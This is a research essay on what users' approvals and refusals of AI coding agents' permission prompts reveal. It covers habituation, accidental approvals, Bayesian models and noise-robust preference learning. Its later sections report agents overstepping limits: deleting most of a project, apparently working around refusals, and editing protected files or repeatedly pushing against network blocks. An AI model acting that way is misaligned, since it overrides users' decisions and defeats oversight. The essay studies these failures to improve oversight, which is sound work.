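| I approve them by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| I refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time | 22.4% |

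Most respondents save their attention for requests that look risky or out of place. That is a sensible way to handle a large number of prompts, and it means that an approval for an unusual deletion is probably better evidence of what the user wants than an approval for a familiar command. But it fails when a harmful request looks familiar, like the push to the public repository, which can use the same two words as the previous twenty pushes.

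The interviews also show that people can have good reasons to read less. Three interviewees pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment, because they rely on the sandbox to limit the damage. Their approvals aren't careless, but they mean roughly "this can't do much harm here", not that the interviewees want each action. A system that applied these approvals outside the sandbox would be making a serious mistake.

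Deadlines have a similar effect. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something, so they decided to test the result and ship it without reading anything. Another said they couldn't go through every request. One person, by contrast, had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

In a separate question, 70.1% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, which fits poorly with the third who skim requests and the fifth who approve by default. Salerno and colleagues think the true share of people who have become less careful is probably higher than 33.6%, because people may not notice or admit the change. The survey may also have attracted people with stronger opinions about permissions than most users have.

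### Changes in attention over time

Researchers studied habituation long before AI agents existed. Salerno and colleagues cite studies of browser warnings and other security messages, which found that a warning's design affects how people respond and that repeated exposure can reduce their attention. Studies of Android phones found that people paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them. Other Android studies found that people's preferences about access depended on the context. So people can have real preferences about permissions and still answer the prompts without much thought.

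There is less evidence about how people's attention to agents changes over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied a related task, the review of pull requests written by coding agents. The researchers analyzed 11,429 reviews made on GitHub over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. They split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half.

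Reviewers approved 30.1% of the agents' pull requests in the earlier half and 36.8% in the later half. With reviews ordered by the reviewers' experience, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. The pull requests weren't getting smaller. Reviewers in the same projects also became less willing to approve code written by people during those months, so they weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

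Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good, been overloaded, or approved out of habit. The researchers favour habit, mixed with a growing workload, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. They argue that reviewers who had only gained trust would have approved more but kept inspecting the code as closely.

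This argument isn't very convincing, because approvals would also rise and comments fall if the agents had started writing better code. All four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. It is also reasonable to inspect someone's work less closely once they have proved reliable. And while 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest didn't change.

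The study therefore shows that approvals can drift as people gain experience with agents, but not whether the drift is a mistake. People might respond to permission prompts out of habit more than they do in code reviews. Users approve nearly every permission prompt, so they get much less practice at saying no than the reviewers in this study, who approved only about a third of what they saw.

### Approvals behind damaged files

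Another way to judge approvals is to check what users had agreed to in cases where an agent did harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. In 158 of the reports, the agent had done confirmed harm. The others described a demonstrated attack or a weakness that could lead to harm.

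Of the reports that said whether the user could recover from the damage, 40% involved a permanent loss. The researchers attributed each reported incident to failures in the model, the surrounding software or the user's review, and many had more than one cause. Failures in the user's review contributed to 105 of the 290 incidents.

In 80 of those 105 cases, the problem was automatic approval, for example because the user had turned on a mode that allows every action. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. A few cases fell into both groups.

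Neither group is direct evidence of habitual clicking. A user who has turned off the prompts isn't clicking at all. Zhong and colleagues think people turn them off to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. If so, the cause is fatigue, but that fatigue never appears in a record of approvals. One Cursor user turned off the protection against deletion so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user did want some files deleted, but it was a mistake to treat that as permission for every later deletion.

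Users may have read every word of an uninformative prompt and still not known what they were approving. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In another example, to replace one word in a file, Codex asked the user to approve a dense line of several chained commands. It also offered not to ask again about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. Reading more carefully would have helped the user only if they could work out what the commands would do.

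These reports can't show how often approvals lead to harm. People post about an agent that deleted their work but not about one they stopped in time, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without trouble. An AI agent also did much of the sorting, although the researchers labelled 100 reports themselves and reviewed the agent's labels for the rest.

### Accidental answers

Users sometimes approve an agent's request by accident, and these approvals show neither preference nor habit. The evidence for this is thin. Apart from the Shift+Tab fault in Claude Code, it consists mostly of complaints from individual users of Cursor's code editor, and there is no reliable figure for how often accidental approvals happen.

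*1.5.5 Popup grabbing &lt;enter&gt; key again wiping out code* describes an accidental approval. A user was typing a message while the agent worked, and a request to check out files appeared just as the user pressed Enter to send the message. The keypress approved the request, and the user lost files from the workspace. The user said Cursor had fixed this problem once before.

*Inadvertent typing due to cursor bug* (2025) describes the same fault a few versions later. Sometimes the text the user was typing landed in the code instead of the message box, and sometimes pressing Enter ran a command the agent had just suggested. The user said the bug occurred two or three times an hour but didn't give separate counts for stray typing and accidental approvals. Cursor's staff couldn't reproduce the bug.

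In *Allow button on subagents misbehaving*, a user running a May 2026 version reported that clicking anywhere on a row, even to inspect its command, approved the command. A staff member first thought the click only opened a view where the command still awaited approval. The user replied that the command ran immediately, and the staff member asked for a recording.

Users can also refuse a request by accident. In *Queing the next messages cancels dialog to run the command*, a user pressed a keyboard shortcut to send a message and cancelled a command they wanted to approve. Cursor's staff recognised the problem as one of a group of similar faults and advised users to answer any waiting request before sending a message.

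In three of these four cases, the prompt appeared while the user was doing something else, and a key that normally sends a message answered it instead. Software could record whether the user was typing when a prompt appeared and ignore answers that arrive before anyone could have read the prompt. Without such a check, a system that learns from approvals would treat the loss of files in the first case as something the user had agreed to.

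### How to separate stable wishes from stable habits

The consistent answers that Wu and colleagues found could come from habit as easily as from preference. Better evidence of real preferences is that the answers changed with the content. Participants answered questions about entertainment differently from questions about money, which they wouldn't have done if they weren't reading them. But they were reading about invented situations, with no work waiting. Anthropic's testers were in the middle of a coding session, and most of them gave the usual answer even when the content became dangerous. People can have stable preferences and still fail to express them when a prompt interrupts their work.

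To find out which of the two a particular set of approvals reflects, researchers could change one thing at a time and see whether the answers change:

| What the researchers change | If the approvals express a wish | If they come from habit |
|---|---|---|
| The action, while the prompt keeps its usual layout | The user refuses actions they don't want | The user approves as before |
| The number of prompts that came earlier | The answer stays the same | Later requests get more approvals |
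| The layout of the prompt, while the action stays the same | The answer stays the same | The user slows down and refuses more at first |
| The time of the question, by asking again after work | The user confirms the earlier answer | The user takes back some approvals |

Anthropic's experiment combined the first two changes, but in a project that didn't belong to the testers. A stronger version would use developers' own projects and replace the text of an occasional prompt, chosen at random, without running anything harmful. The changed prompt would also have to show the difference clearly. If the developer in the push example approved a prompt that showed only `git push`, the mistake would be due to the poor prompt rather than the developer's carelessness.

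Response time is an unreliable way to tell whether an approval was deliberate or habitual. Someone who approves a prompt a fifth of a second after it appears can't have read it. But an experienced developer can recognise `npm test` in a second and approve it deliberately, and a slow answer may only mean that the developer was away from the desk.

Trust is harder to separate from habit, because in both cases the user reads less and approves more. The difference should appear after the agent makes a mistake. A user who trusted the agent because of its good record now has a reason to read more carefully, especially when a similar request comes up, while one who approves out of habit will probably soon go back to clicking "approve" without reading closely. Wu and colleagues saw some sign of the more careful response when their imaginary assistant asked for data it didn't need, but their study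 lasted only minutes. Nobody has followed the same users for months, before and after a mistake by an agent working on their own files.

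## How much can be inferred from an unreliable record of approvals?

Twenty approvals might reveal something about what the developer wants, even if nobody ever learns whether any particular one came from preference or habit. The software's designers assume how the developer's preferences affect their clicks, and the software works out which preferences would best explain the clicks on record. If the assumption is wrong, the conclusion can be wrong no matter how many clicks there are.

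### A model of imperfect choices

The usual assumption is that people are "noisily rational". They tend to choose what they want, and they make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the chance that a person chooses option c as

P(c) = e^(β·r(c)) / Σ e^(β·r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, a number for how good its result would be for the person. The sum in the denominator covers all available options, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. If β is 0, the person is equally likely to pick any option, and when β is large, they almost always pick the best.

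For a permission prompt with two buttons, the formula becomes

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is how much better the user would find it if the action went ahead. If βΔ is 2, the user approves 88% of the time. After each click, the software applies Bayes' rule: it multiplies the earlier probability of each possible wish by the chance that this wish would have produced the click, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

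The software also needs to know which options the user was choosing between. A developer who gives a plain yes twenty times may have chosen it over "don't ask again" each time. Jeon and colleagues argue that a person's choice among kinds of feedback is informative too. If so, the plain approvals are some evidence that the developer wanted to keep seeing the prompts, though a hurried developer may have just pressed the first button.

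The noisily rational model describes habit badly. Under the formula, a user who pays no attention approves half of all requests, whereas a real user who pays no attention probably approves nearly all of them. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, has a model that can represent this. Xing wrote it for people who compare two AI responses, but it also suits approvals:

log-odds of approval = η + βΔ

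The new term, η, is the user's default tendency to approve, and β now stands for attention. Someone who clicks "yes" without looking has a large η and a β of 0, so their answers contain no information about Δ.

Xing proves that choices alone can't separate the three quantities. If a developer approves 97% of pushes, the log-odds of approval are about 3.5. That could reflect a strong wish, with η at 0 and βΔ at 3.5, or pure habit, with η at 3.5 and β at 0. With more clicks, we could estimate the 3.5 more precisely, but we still couldn't tell how much of it comes from wish and how much from habit.

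### Why behaviour alone can't separate wishes from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions, and many combinations of R and p produce the same ones. At least three would explain a developer who approves every push:

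- The developer wants every push and approves what they want.
- The developer wants none of the pushes and reliably approves what they don't want.
- The developer has no preference and approves everything.

The record can't rule out that someone reliably approves what they don't want, absurd as that sounds. More data wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

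Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that for any sensible account of a person's wishes and mistakes, an equally good account with the opposite wishes is about as simple. Explanations like the three above are simpler still. This part of the argument is less rigorous, because how simple an explanation is depends on the computer language used to write it, and there is no settled definition of a "reasonable" language.

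Systems can still learn from approvals despite this result, but designers must add assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and they can't get those assumptions from behaviour alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, for example that Anthropic's testers didn't want the dangerous commands to run.

Software can infer a lot from unreliable approvals under a strong enough assumption about how people choose. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows that software can learn people's goals even when those people have false beliefs about their surroundings, provided that their choices follow a particular formula. If that formula described how people answer permission prompts, the result would help when a user approves an action expecting it to do something else.

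Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, assume instead that a person has an impulsive part that reacts first and a deliberate part that decides only when the impulsive part doesn't act. This assumption fits habit better. Their example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest wants more and refills the bowl may make things worse, but could safely refill a bowl of salad. Similarly, a habit of approving pushes might do harm even if a habit of approving `npm test` doesn't.

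Kleinberg and colleagues treat the wishes of the deliberate part of a person as the person's real preferences. Behaviour can't confirm this assumption, but it seems reasonable for permissions, since the deliberate part has to deal with the consequences.

### What twenty approvals are worth

A simple version of this model shows how much we could infer from the twenty approvals. Suppose the developer either wants pushes to the private server or doesn't. A developer who wants them always approves, while one who doesn't still approves each push with probability h, through habit or inattention.

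Let h be 0.864, the share of Anthropic's testers who approved a clearly dangerous command. Nobody has measured h for ordinary pushes, so the figure is only illustrative. Suppose also that before the first prompt there is a 95% probability that the developer wants the pushes, or odds of 19 to 1.

Each approval is certain if the developer wants the push and has probability h if not, so one approval multiplies the odds by 1/h, or about 1.16. If the lapses are independent, twenty approvals multiply the odds by

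(1/0.864)^20 ≈ 18.6

The odds rise to about 354 to 1, a probability of 99.7%.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. It means that a developer who has just approved nineteen unwanted pushes is no more likely than anyone else to approve the twentieth, whereas habit would make that approval more likely. Suppose instead that 86.4% of users approve everything and the rest refuse every unwanted action. The first approval then rules out a careful user facing an unwanted push, and the other nineteen add no information. All twenty approvals together raise the odds that the developer wants the pushes by a factor of only about 1.16, to a probability of just over 95.6%.

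Jeon and colleagues state the same condition for combining several pieces of feedback. Their formula multiplies the probabilities only if the signals are independent given the person's wishes. Anthropic's experiment can't show whether lapses are independent, because each tester saw only one dangerous command.

The independence assumption matters more than the exact value of h. In Yan's experiment, people who were asked about every action approved 40% of the overreach. With that figure instead, the results are:

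| Chance of approving an unwanted push | If lapses are independent | If the same users approve everything |
|---|---|---|
| 86.4% | Odds rise 18.6 times, to 99.7% | Odds rise 1.16 times, to just over 95.6% |
| 40% | Odds rise about 91 million times, to almost 100% | Odds rise 2.5 times, to 97.9% |

Even a small group of habitual approvers limits what can be inferred from a record of approvals. If 10% of users approve everything, no number of approvals can raise the odds more than tenfold, however careful everyone else is. If the odds start at 19 to 1, the probability can't rise above about 99.5%.

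All these figures concern pushes to the private server, not to a public one.

### When to act without asking

How certain the software should be depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, B the benefit of skipping a prompt for a wanted action, and C the cost of a false grant. On average, acting without asking is worthwhile if

pB > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

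p > C / (B + C)

In other words, the odds that the user wants the action must be higher than C/B. If a mistake does 1,000 times as much harm as skipping a prompt does good, p must exceed 99.9%. Even on the optimistic assumption that lapses are independent, reaching that threshold would take 28 approvals, so 20 aren't enough. If more than about 1.9% of users approve everything, no number of approvals would be enough.

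If a mistake is only ten times as bad as a prompt, as it might be for a small local edit, p needs to be only 91%. The software could then act on the starting probability of 95%, before the user had approved anything. From that starting point, the twenty approvals change the decision only when a mistake is between 19 and 354 times as bad as a prompt. If the same users approve everything, that range shrinks to 19 to 22.

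If Hedwig's score were the true probability that the developer wanted the action, its lower threshold of 0.20 would make sense under the formula only if the harm from a false grant were a quarter of the benefit from a skipped prompt.

The threshold for automating is lower when users approve prompts carelessly. The formula assumes that a user who sees the prompt will answer it correctly. If the user would approve an unwanted action with probability h, the prompt prevents only a fraction (1 − h) of the harm, and the odds need to exceed only (1 − h)C/B. With h at 0.864 and C at 1,000B, the threshold falls from 1,000 to 1 to 136 to 1. Careless users therefore lose little protection when the prompts disappear. The prompt's weakness is a good reason to replace it with a better check, but it doesn't show that the user gave permission.

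### Using response time to estimate attention

Designers could try to use response time to find out which approvals the user gave attentively, since software can record it without interrupting anyone. But research on learning preferences mostly interprets response time in a way that would be dangerous for this purpose.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a standard psychological model in which a person gathers evidence for two options until it reaches a limit on one side. If one option is much better, the evidence builds up quickly and so does the decision. In the simplest version, with the options coded as +1 and −1,

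strength of preference = average choice / average response time

Response times can provably greatly reduce the data needed to learn preferences when those preferences are strong. When someone always picks the same option, their choices reveal little about how much they prefer it, but the speed of those choices provides that information. *ResponseRank* (2025) also treats a faster answer as a sign of a stronger preference.

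Suppose two developers approve every push, one after half a second and the other after five seconds. The formula gives the faster developer a preference ten times as strong, even if that developer was faster only because they weren't reading.

Sawarni and colleagues subtract from each response time the time a person needs to take in the question, which they treat as known in their main analysis. A permission system could use that time to screen out impossibly fast answers, but not slower careless ones.

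*Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) suggests a more useful measure by recording how long people attend to each criterion as well as how long they take overall. When a developer approves a push, the software could check whether they had looked at the destination. This assumes that developers understand what they look at, and it would require closer monitoring than many users might accept.

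### Planting test prompts

Another option is to plant harmless test prompts that the user should refuse, as Anthropic did once per tester. Repeated tests could estimate h for each user and show whether that user's lapses cluster.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, make a theoretical case for such tests. They simulated users who repeatedly chose among options with unknown chances of success. Some users misperceived the results. With one kind of fixed bias, a biased user in one environment behaves exactly like an unbiased user in another. Even after 800 choices, the researchers' classifiers told the two apart no better than chance.

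The researchers then simulated an observer who made an option fail on purpose. Unbiased users stopped choosing it, while users with confirmation bias discounted the failures and kept choosing it. This separated the two types almost completely within 16 rounds when the observer forced the choice, and within 27 when users chose freely. But the test can fail completely when the bias is fixed, meaning that it doesn't depend on what the user believes.

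Biechy and colleagues did not test people, and the biased users they modeled misjudge results instead of clicking out of habit. They warn that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice. They want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes and would limit tests to low-stakes settings where people have consented. A harmless test prompt is less intrusive, but users should still know that the software may show them one.

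It takes far fewer test prompts to detect a careless user than to confirm that a user is careful. A user who misses only 5% of bad requests would approve three tests in a row about once in 8,000 times, so three approvals in a row are a strong sign of carelessness. But the software would need 59 refusals in a row to show with 95% confidence that a user misses fewer than 5%. At one test per hundred prompts, that would take 5,900 prompts.

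These calculations assume that bad requests in real work are as easy to spot as the tests, but a bad push that looks familiar may be harder to spot. More frequent tests would give faster results, but they might make people more careful than usual.

### Correcting for wrong labels

If software can't identify the careless approvals, it might still correct for their overall rate. Researchers have developed many such corrections for training language models on human comparisons, in which a person sees two responses and picks the better one. A common training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model to favour the response that the person picked. A robust version assumes that each label is wrong with a known probability ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its formula:

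corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction cancels the average effect of the wrong labels. If ε is 0.5, the denominator is 0 and the method fails, because the labels are pure noise.

Random errors are manageable. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the model still improved along the same general trend, though it probably needed more data before it followed that trend. Human labels can be less reliable still. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that people's labels contradicted the true reward 55% and 60% of the time in two robot datasets. In a separate test with artificial errors, every method did worse as the error rate approached 50%.

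Careless approvals differ from random errors because they nearly all go in one direction. In the push example, 5% of requests are unwanted at the start, and users approve 86.4% of those. Most labels on unwanted actions, the ones that matter, are therefore wrong, even though only 4.3% of all labels are. A designer who looked only at the overall error rate might think it harmless.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) handles one-sided errors in comparisons, partly by relying on the fact that the order of the two responses can be swapped. Approvals lack this symmetry because approving an action and refusing it are not interchangeable.

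For approvals, a simple correction would start from the overall approval rate A. If w is the share of actions that users want, then A = w + (1 − w)h, and so

w = (A − h) / (1 − h)

With A at 97%, the answer depends almost entirely on h:

| Assumed chance of approving an unwanted action | Estimated share of actions that users want |
|---|---|
| 40% | 95% |
| 86.4% | 78% |
| 95% | 40% |
| 97% | 0% |

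The same approval rate could therefore come from users who want almost everything or from users who want nothing. To use the correction, a designer must measure h separately, for example with test prompts.

### Tests of noise-robust learning

Newer methods estimate which labels are wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives every comparison a weight between 0 and 1. Labels that match the model's predictions get high weights, and labels that strongly contradict them get lower ones. At a weight of 0, the method treats the label as reversed.

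One test of RW-DPO used a small language model and 19,852 comparisons, with up to 30% of the labels reversed at random. A judge model then compared the trained model's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. A score of 50% means the two were equally good.

| Training method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
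| DPO corrected for the known error rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO, an earlier method that judges each label | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The results are impressive, but the added errors were random. RW-DPO also scored 52.8% when the researchers reversed no labels, so the added errors don't explain all of its advantage. It flagged only 30% to 31% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones.

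Luo and colleagues also ran simulations in which the errors depended on a feature of the options, much as users might approve a command out of habit because it looks familiar. None of the corrections helped much. The error in the direction of the learned preference was 0.59 with ordinary training, 0.57 to 0.59 with the corrections, and 0.15 with the true labels. When most labels of a certain kind are wrong in the same way, the model learns the mistake and then treats the labels that agree with it as reliable.

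Any method is also limited in what it can learn from one answer. Suppose 88% of honest answers would favour one option, and a given label is as likely to be reversed as not. Even a method given the true preferences would be wrong 12% of the time about whether the label was reversed.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) did much better with errors that depended on content in *When Human Preferences Flip*. Their method learns to predict when a label is likely to be wrong, using features such as response length. After the researchers reversed 40% of the labels in a dataset according to a formula, their model identified the preferred response 70.8% of the time, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 47.7% for the version that corrects for a fixed error rate.

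This shows that software can correct for systematic errors if its model of their causes is roughly right. In this test it was, because the formula that created the errors had the same general form as the one the method was meant to learn. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving their method only the length features, but real carelessness may not follow such a simple pattern. For permission prompts, useful features might include the number of earlier prompts in the session and the length of the command. Designers would need some reliably labelled approvals to check whether these features predict mistakes.

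*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) is more pessimistic. It studied choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice and then defend the option they didn't pick. Targeted errors did far more damage than the same number of random ones, and the paper argues that methods designed for random noise can't remove them.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lowers β, the reliability assigned to an answer, when a language model detects a likely bias. This improved learning even when the detection was imperfect. The paper also warns of paternalism, since a model is overruling what people explicitly said. For permissions, this danger is smaller if the software only asks again when an approval is doubtful, and would be much greater if it also discounted refusals.

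### Giving repeated approvals less weight

A cruder remedy is to give repeated approvals less weight. Xing shows that when attention is low, the information in an answer scales with the square of attention, so an answer given with a tenth of the attention carries about a hundredth of the information. A few careful answers can therefore provide more information than a long record of careless ones.

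Survey researchers have a standard way to discount similar answers. If n answers have a correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the twenty approvals count as 1.9. Applied to the push example as a rule of thumb, this raises the probability from 95% to only about 96%. The designer still has to choose ρ, and a record of approvals alone doesn't reveal it.

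Giving more weight to recent approvals, as Shukla and colleagues suggest for Hedwig, could discount the best evidence. If attention declines with repetition, the user considered the oldest approvals most carefully.

### Leaving the decision to the user

When the software is still unsure, it can abstain and ask. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a model that proposes a new route for network traffic without knowing whether the operator would approve. The model should explain the trade-off and ask for confirmation.

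A predictor's confidence is a poor guide to when to ask, because people who approve out of habit are easy to predict. A more cautious system would calculate the probability under several assumptions about habit and act without asking only if every result passed the threshold. With C at 100B, the developer's twenty approvals would pass if the lapses were independent but fail if the same users approve everything, so the software would ask.

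It could also follow Yan's compromise and ask the user to confirm a proposed rule. This assumes that people read a proposed rule more carefully than a routine prompt. If they would accept an unwanted rule only 20% of the time, one confirmation would multiply the odds by five, as much as eleven independent approvals in the earlier calculation. The confirmation could also settle which destinations the rule covers, which no number of identical approvals can do.

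Nobody has measured how often people accept an unwanted rule, and the rate would probably rise if the software proposed rules too often. Starting from odds of 19 to 1, a confirmation could justify an action with C at 1,000B only if people accepted unwanted rules less than 1.9% of the time. When C is that high, reducing it may be easier, for example by holding each push for a few minutes so that the developer can cancel it.

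## What does a rejection rule out?

Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of permission prompts, so we should learn more from one refusal than from one approval. How much more depends on how often people refuse actions they don't really object to, for example because the timing is wrong.

Suppose again that users don't want 5% of the actions an agent requests. If they refuse 13.6% of those unwanted actions, as Anthropic's testers did with the dangerous command, these refusals make up about 0.7% of all requests. More than three-quarters of the 3% of requests that users refuse would then be for actions they generally want. If users instead refuse 60% of unwanted actions, as in Yan's experiment, those refusals account for the whole 3%.

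Even with the lower figure, a refusal makes the odds that an action is unwanted 5.6 times higher, while an approval lowers them by a factor of only 1.13. But the refusal doesn't show what the user objected to.

### What the user may be refusing

Suppose an agent is testing a program that has to log in to a database. The agent asks to read the file where the user keeps passwords, and the user clicks "no".

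| What the user refuses | What they might say | What the agent could do next |
|---|---|---|
| This action | "Not that file" | Ask the user for a test account |
| This method | "I'll log in myself" | Prepare the test and leave the login to the user |
| This moment | "Not while I'm sharing my screen" | Do other work and ask again later |
| The whole aim | "Nothing that needs my password" | Drop the database test and continue with the rest |
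| The wording | "Which password, and what for?" | Ask again with those details |
| Nothing, because it was a misclick | "I meant yes" | Wait for the user to correct the answer |

Salerno and colleagues also use a password file to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out every action that depends on it. Their survey suggests that a refusal involving passwords often does rule out all of them, since 61.7% of respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Only 23.4% would never let an agent delete files, although 69.2% were less willing to allow deletion than other actions. One interviewee asks for the agent's reason for deleting something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it personally. That person can refuse the agent's request and still agree that the file should be deleted.

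*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence. It describes a system that suggests the next step to customer support staff, such as sending a reply or closing a chat. Staff can accept the suggestion or do something else. The researchers collected 9,370 rejections over four days, and annotators estimated the reasons for them from samples.

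| Estimated reason for the rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| The suggestion was wrong | 43.2% |
| The suggestion was acceptable, but the employee preferred something else | 37.2% |
| The system lacked information or an ability it needed | 6.9% |
| Other | 12.7% |

In the acceptable cases, staff often wanted a softer message, an optional check or a different order of steps. The annotators worked from the records without asking the staff, so the shares are rough estimates. Staff could also easily do the step themselves, which probably made them more willing to refuse than someone who depends on the agent. Still, software that treated every rejection as a ban would have ruled out many acceptable steps.

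People's written reasons for rejecting something can even be opposites. In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) asked 19 computer scientists which proposed steps an AI research assistant should take when writing a report, and why. The most common reason for leaving a step out was that it narrowed the topic too much (397 cases), but in 261 cases the reason was that it widened the topic too much. In a follow-up, participants disagreed with some of their own earlier choices because their goals had changed.

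Other refusals are about timing. In a study of 30 people, *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) found that participants often rejected help that would compete with their current work. They accepted help when the agent would work during idle time, even if they would have to correct the result.

### When an agent reads a refusal too narrowly

An agent that reads a refusal too narrowly avoids the exact action the user refused but reaches the same result another way. One interviewee suspected Codex of doing this after seeing it stop asking and carry on following several refusals, even though it was in a mode that should have made it ask. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do," the interviewee told Salerno and colleagues.

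The agent may have found a route that respected the refusals, but the interviewee couldn't tell, and the researchers had no logs to check. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents are designed to look for alternatives, and that users often want this, for example when the agent can finish a task without sensitive data.

Experiments on this problem mostly use technical barriers instead of a user's refusal. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) started from real coding sessions and had another model play the user. In one scenario, an agent had to edit a file but found it protected. They counted any attempt to change the protected content, by any route, so they measured whether the agent respected the purpose of the protection.

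All three models the researchers tested sometimes failed to respect a barrier when no written prohibition accompanied it. After the researchers added a prohibition to the project's instruction file, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro always respected the barrier, but Kimi K3 still sometimes did not. Some models may treat a barrier alone as a technical fault to fix, but a written prohibition as someone's decision.

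Other tests also found large differences between agents. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents tried to cross a guarded boundary in 5 of 90 steps. One agent made all five attempts, and the guard stopped them all. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports that agents that ran into a network block did so an average of 10.5 times per trial, compared with 1.4 times for actions that needed higher privileges. The paper attributes the high number mostly to persistence, but an agent that repeats a blocked request hasn't necessarily looked for another way to get the same result.

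### When an agent reads a refusal too widely

An agent that reads a rejection too broadly fails to do work that the user wanted. For example, it might never propose another push because the developer refused one while the tests were running.

Software can also apply a refusal too widely because of how it groups actions. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) counted 64 denials during seven weeks of research work with a coding agent. In 54 of them, the agent had put several commands on one line, and the software blocked the whole line although only one command broke a rule. A user who clicks "no" on such a line also rejects every command in it, even if they object to only one.

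*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) describes three public incidents in which software blocked an action that someone had clearly authorised and left them no way to proceed. In a related case, the software rejected a review that the user had agreed to, because the consent came through another task instead of directly from the user.

A learned penalty can make both mistakes. If Hedwig predicts a 97% chance of approval, a refusal changes its weights about 32 times as much as an approval would, and the change affects other actions with similar features. If the user refuses a push because the tests are unfinished, that refusal also lowers the score of the next push, even after the tests have passed. But an action that looks different and leads to the result the user refused may keep a high score.

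### What a "no" button can express

Permission prompts tend to offer more kinds of "yes" than "no". Binary Ninja's *Understanding Tool Permissions* describes Sidekick, an AI assistant for people who analyse compiled software. Its users can allow one action, or allow a tool or family of tools for the rest of a chat, but they can reject only one action at a time.

Sidekick lets users explain a rejection to the agent by choosing "Reject with Reason..." and filling in a text field. They can also edit a request before approving it if they object only to a detail. Users can set standing rules to "Allow", "Ask" or "Inherit" (which falls back on a broader setting), but not "never", so anyone who wants a permanent ban has to reject each request.

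Claude Code sometimes distinguishes a temporary refusal from a lasting one. The first time an agent in auto mode uses its file tools to read something outside the project's working directories, the user can choose "No, and ask again next time" or "No, and block reads outside the working directories from now on". The second option applies to every later session until someone removes it from the settings.

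If the password file is outside the project, the user must choose between refusing one read and blocking every such read. The agent can't learn from either choice whether it may log in to the database at all.

The user can say that in conversation instead. Anthropic gives the example of telling Claude to wait for a review before deploying. Auto mode's reviewer then blocks deployments until the user lifts the condition in a later message, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that the review has happened. This works well when the user means "not yet", as long as the message stays in the conversation.

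To reject a plan, the user chooses "No, keep planning" and can tell Claude what to change. Users therefore probably want some of the 39% of plans they reject to be revised, not abandoned.

In *AC4A*, a setting determines what the agent does when it lacks a permission. It can ask the user for the permission, suggest an approach that doesn't need the resource, or have a model draft the missing permission for the user to approve. Drafting a permission is useful when the user forgot to grant it, but if the user deliberately refused, the agent is effectively asking the same question again.

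### What auto mode does after a block

When auto mode's reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and, according to Anthropic, an instruction to look in good faith for a safer approach rather than a way around the block. This should help when the reviewer blocks a harmless action by mistake, because Claude can usually continue after one retry.

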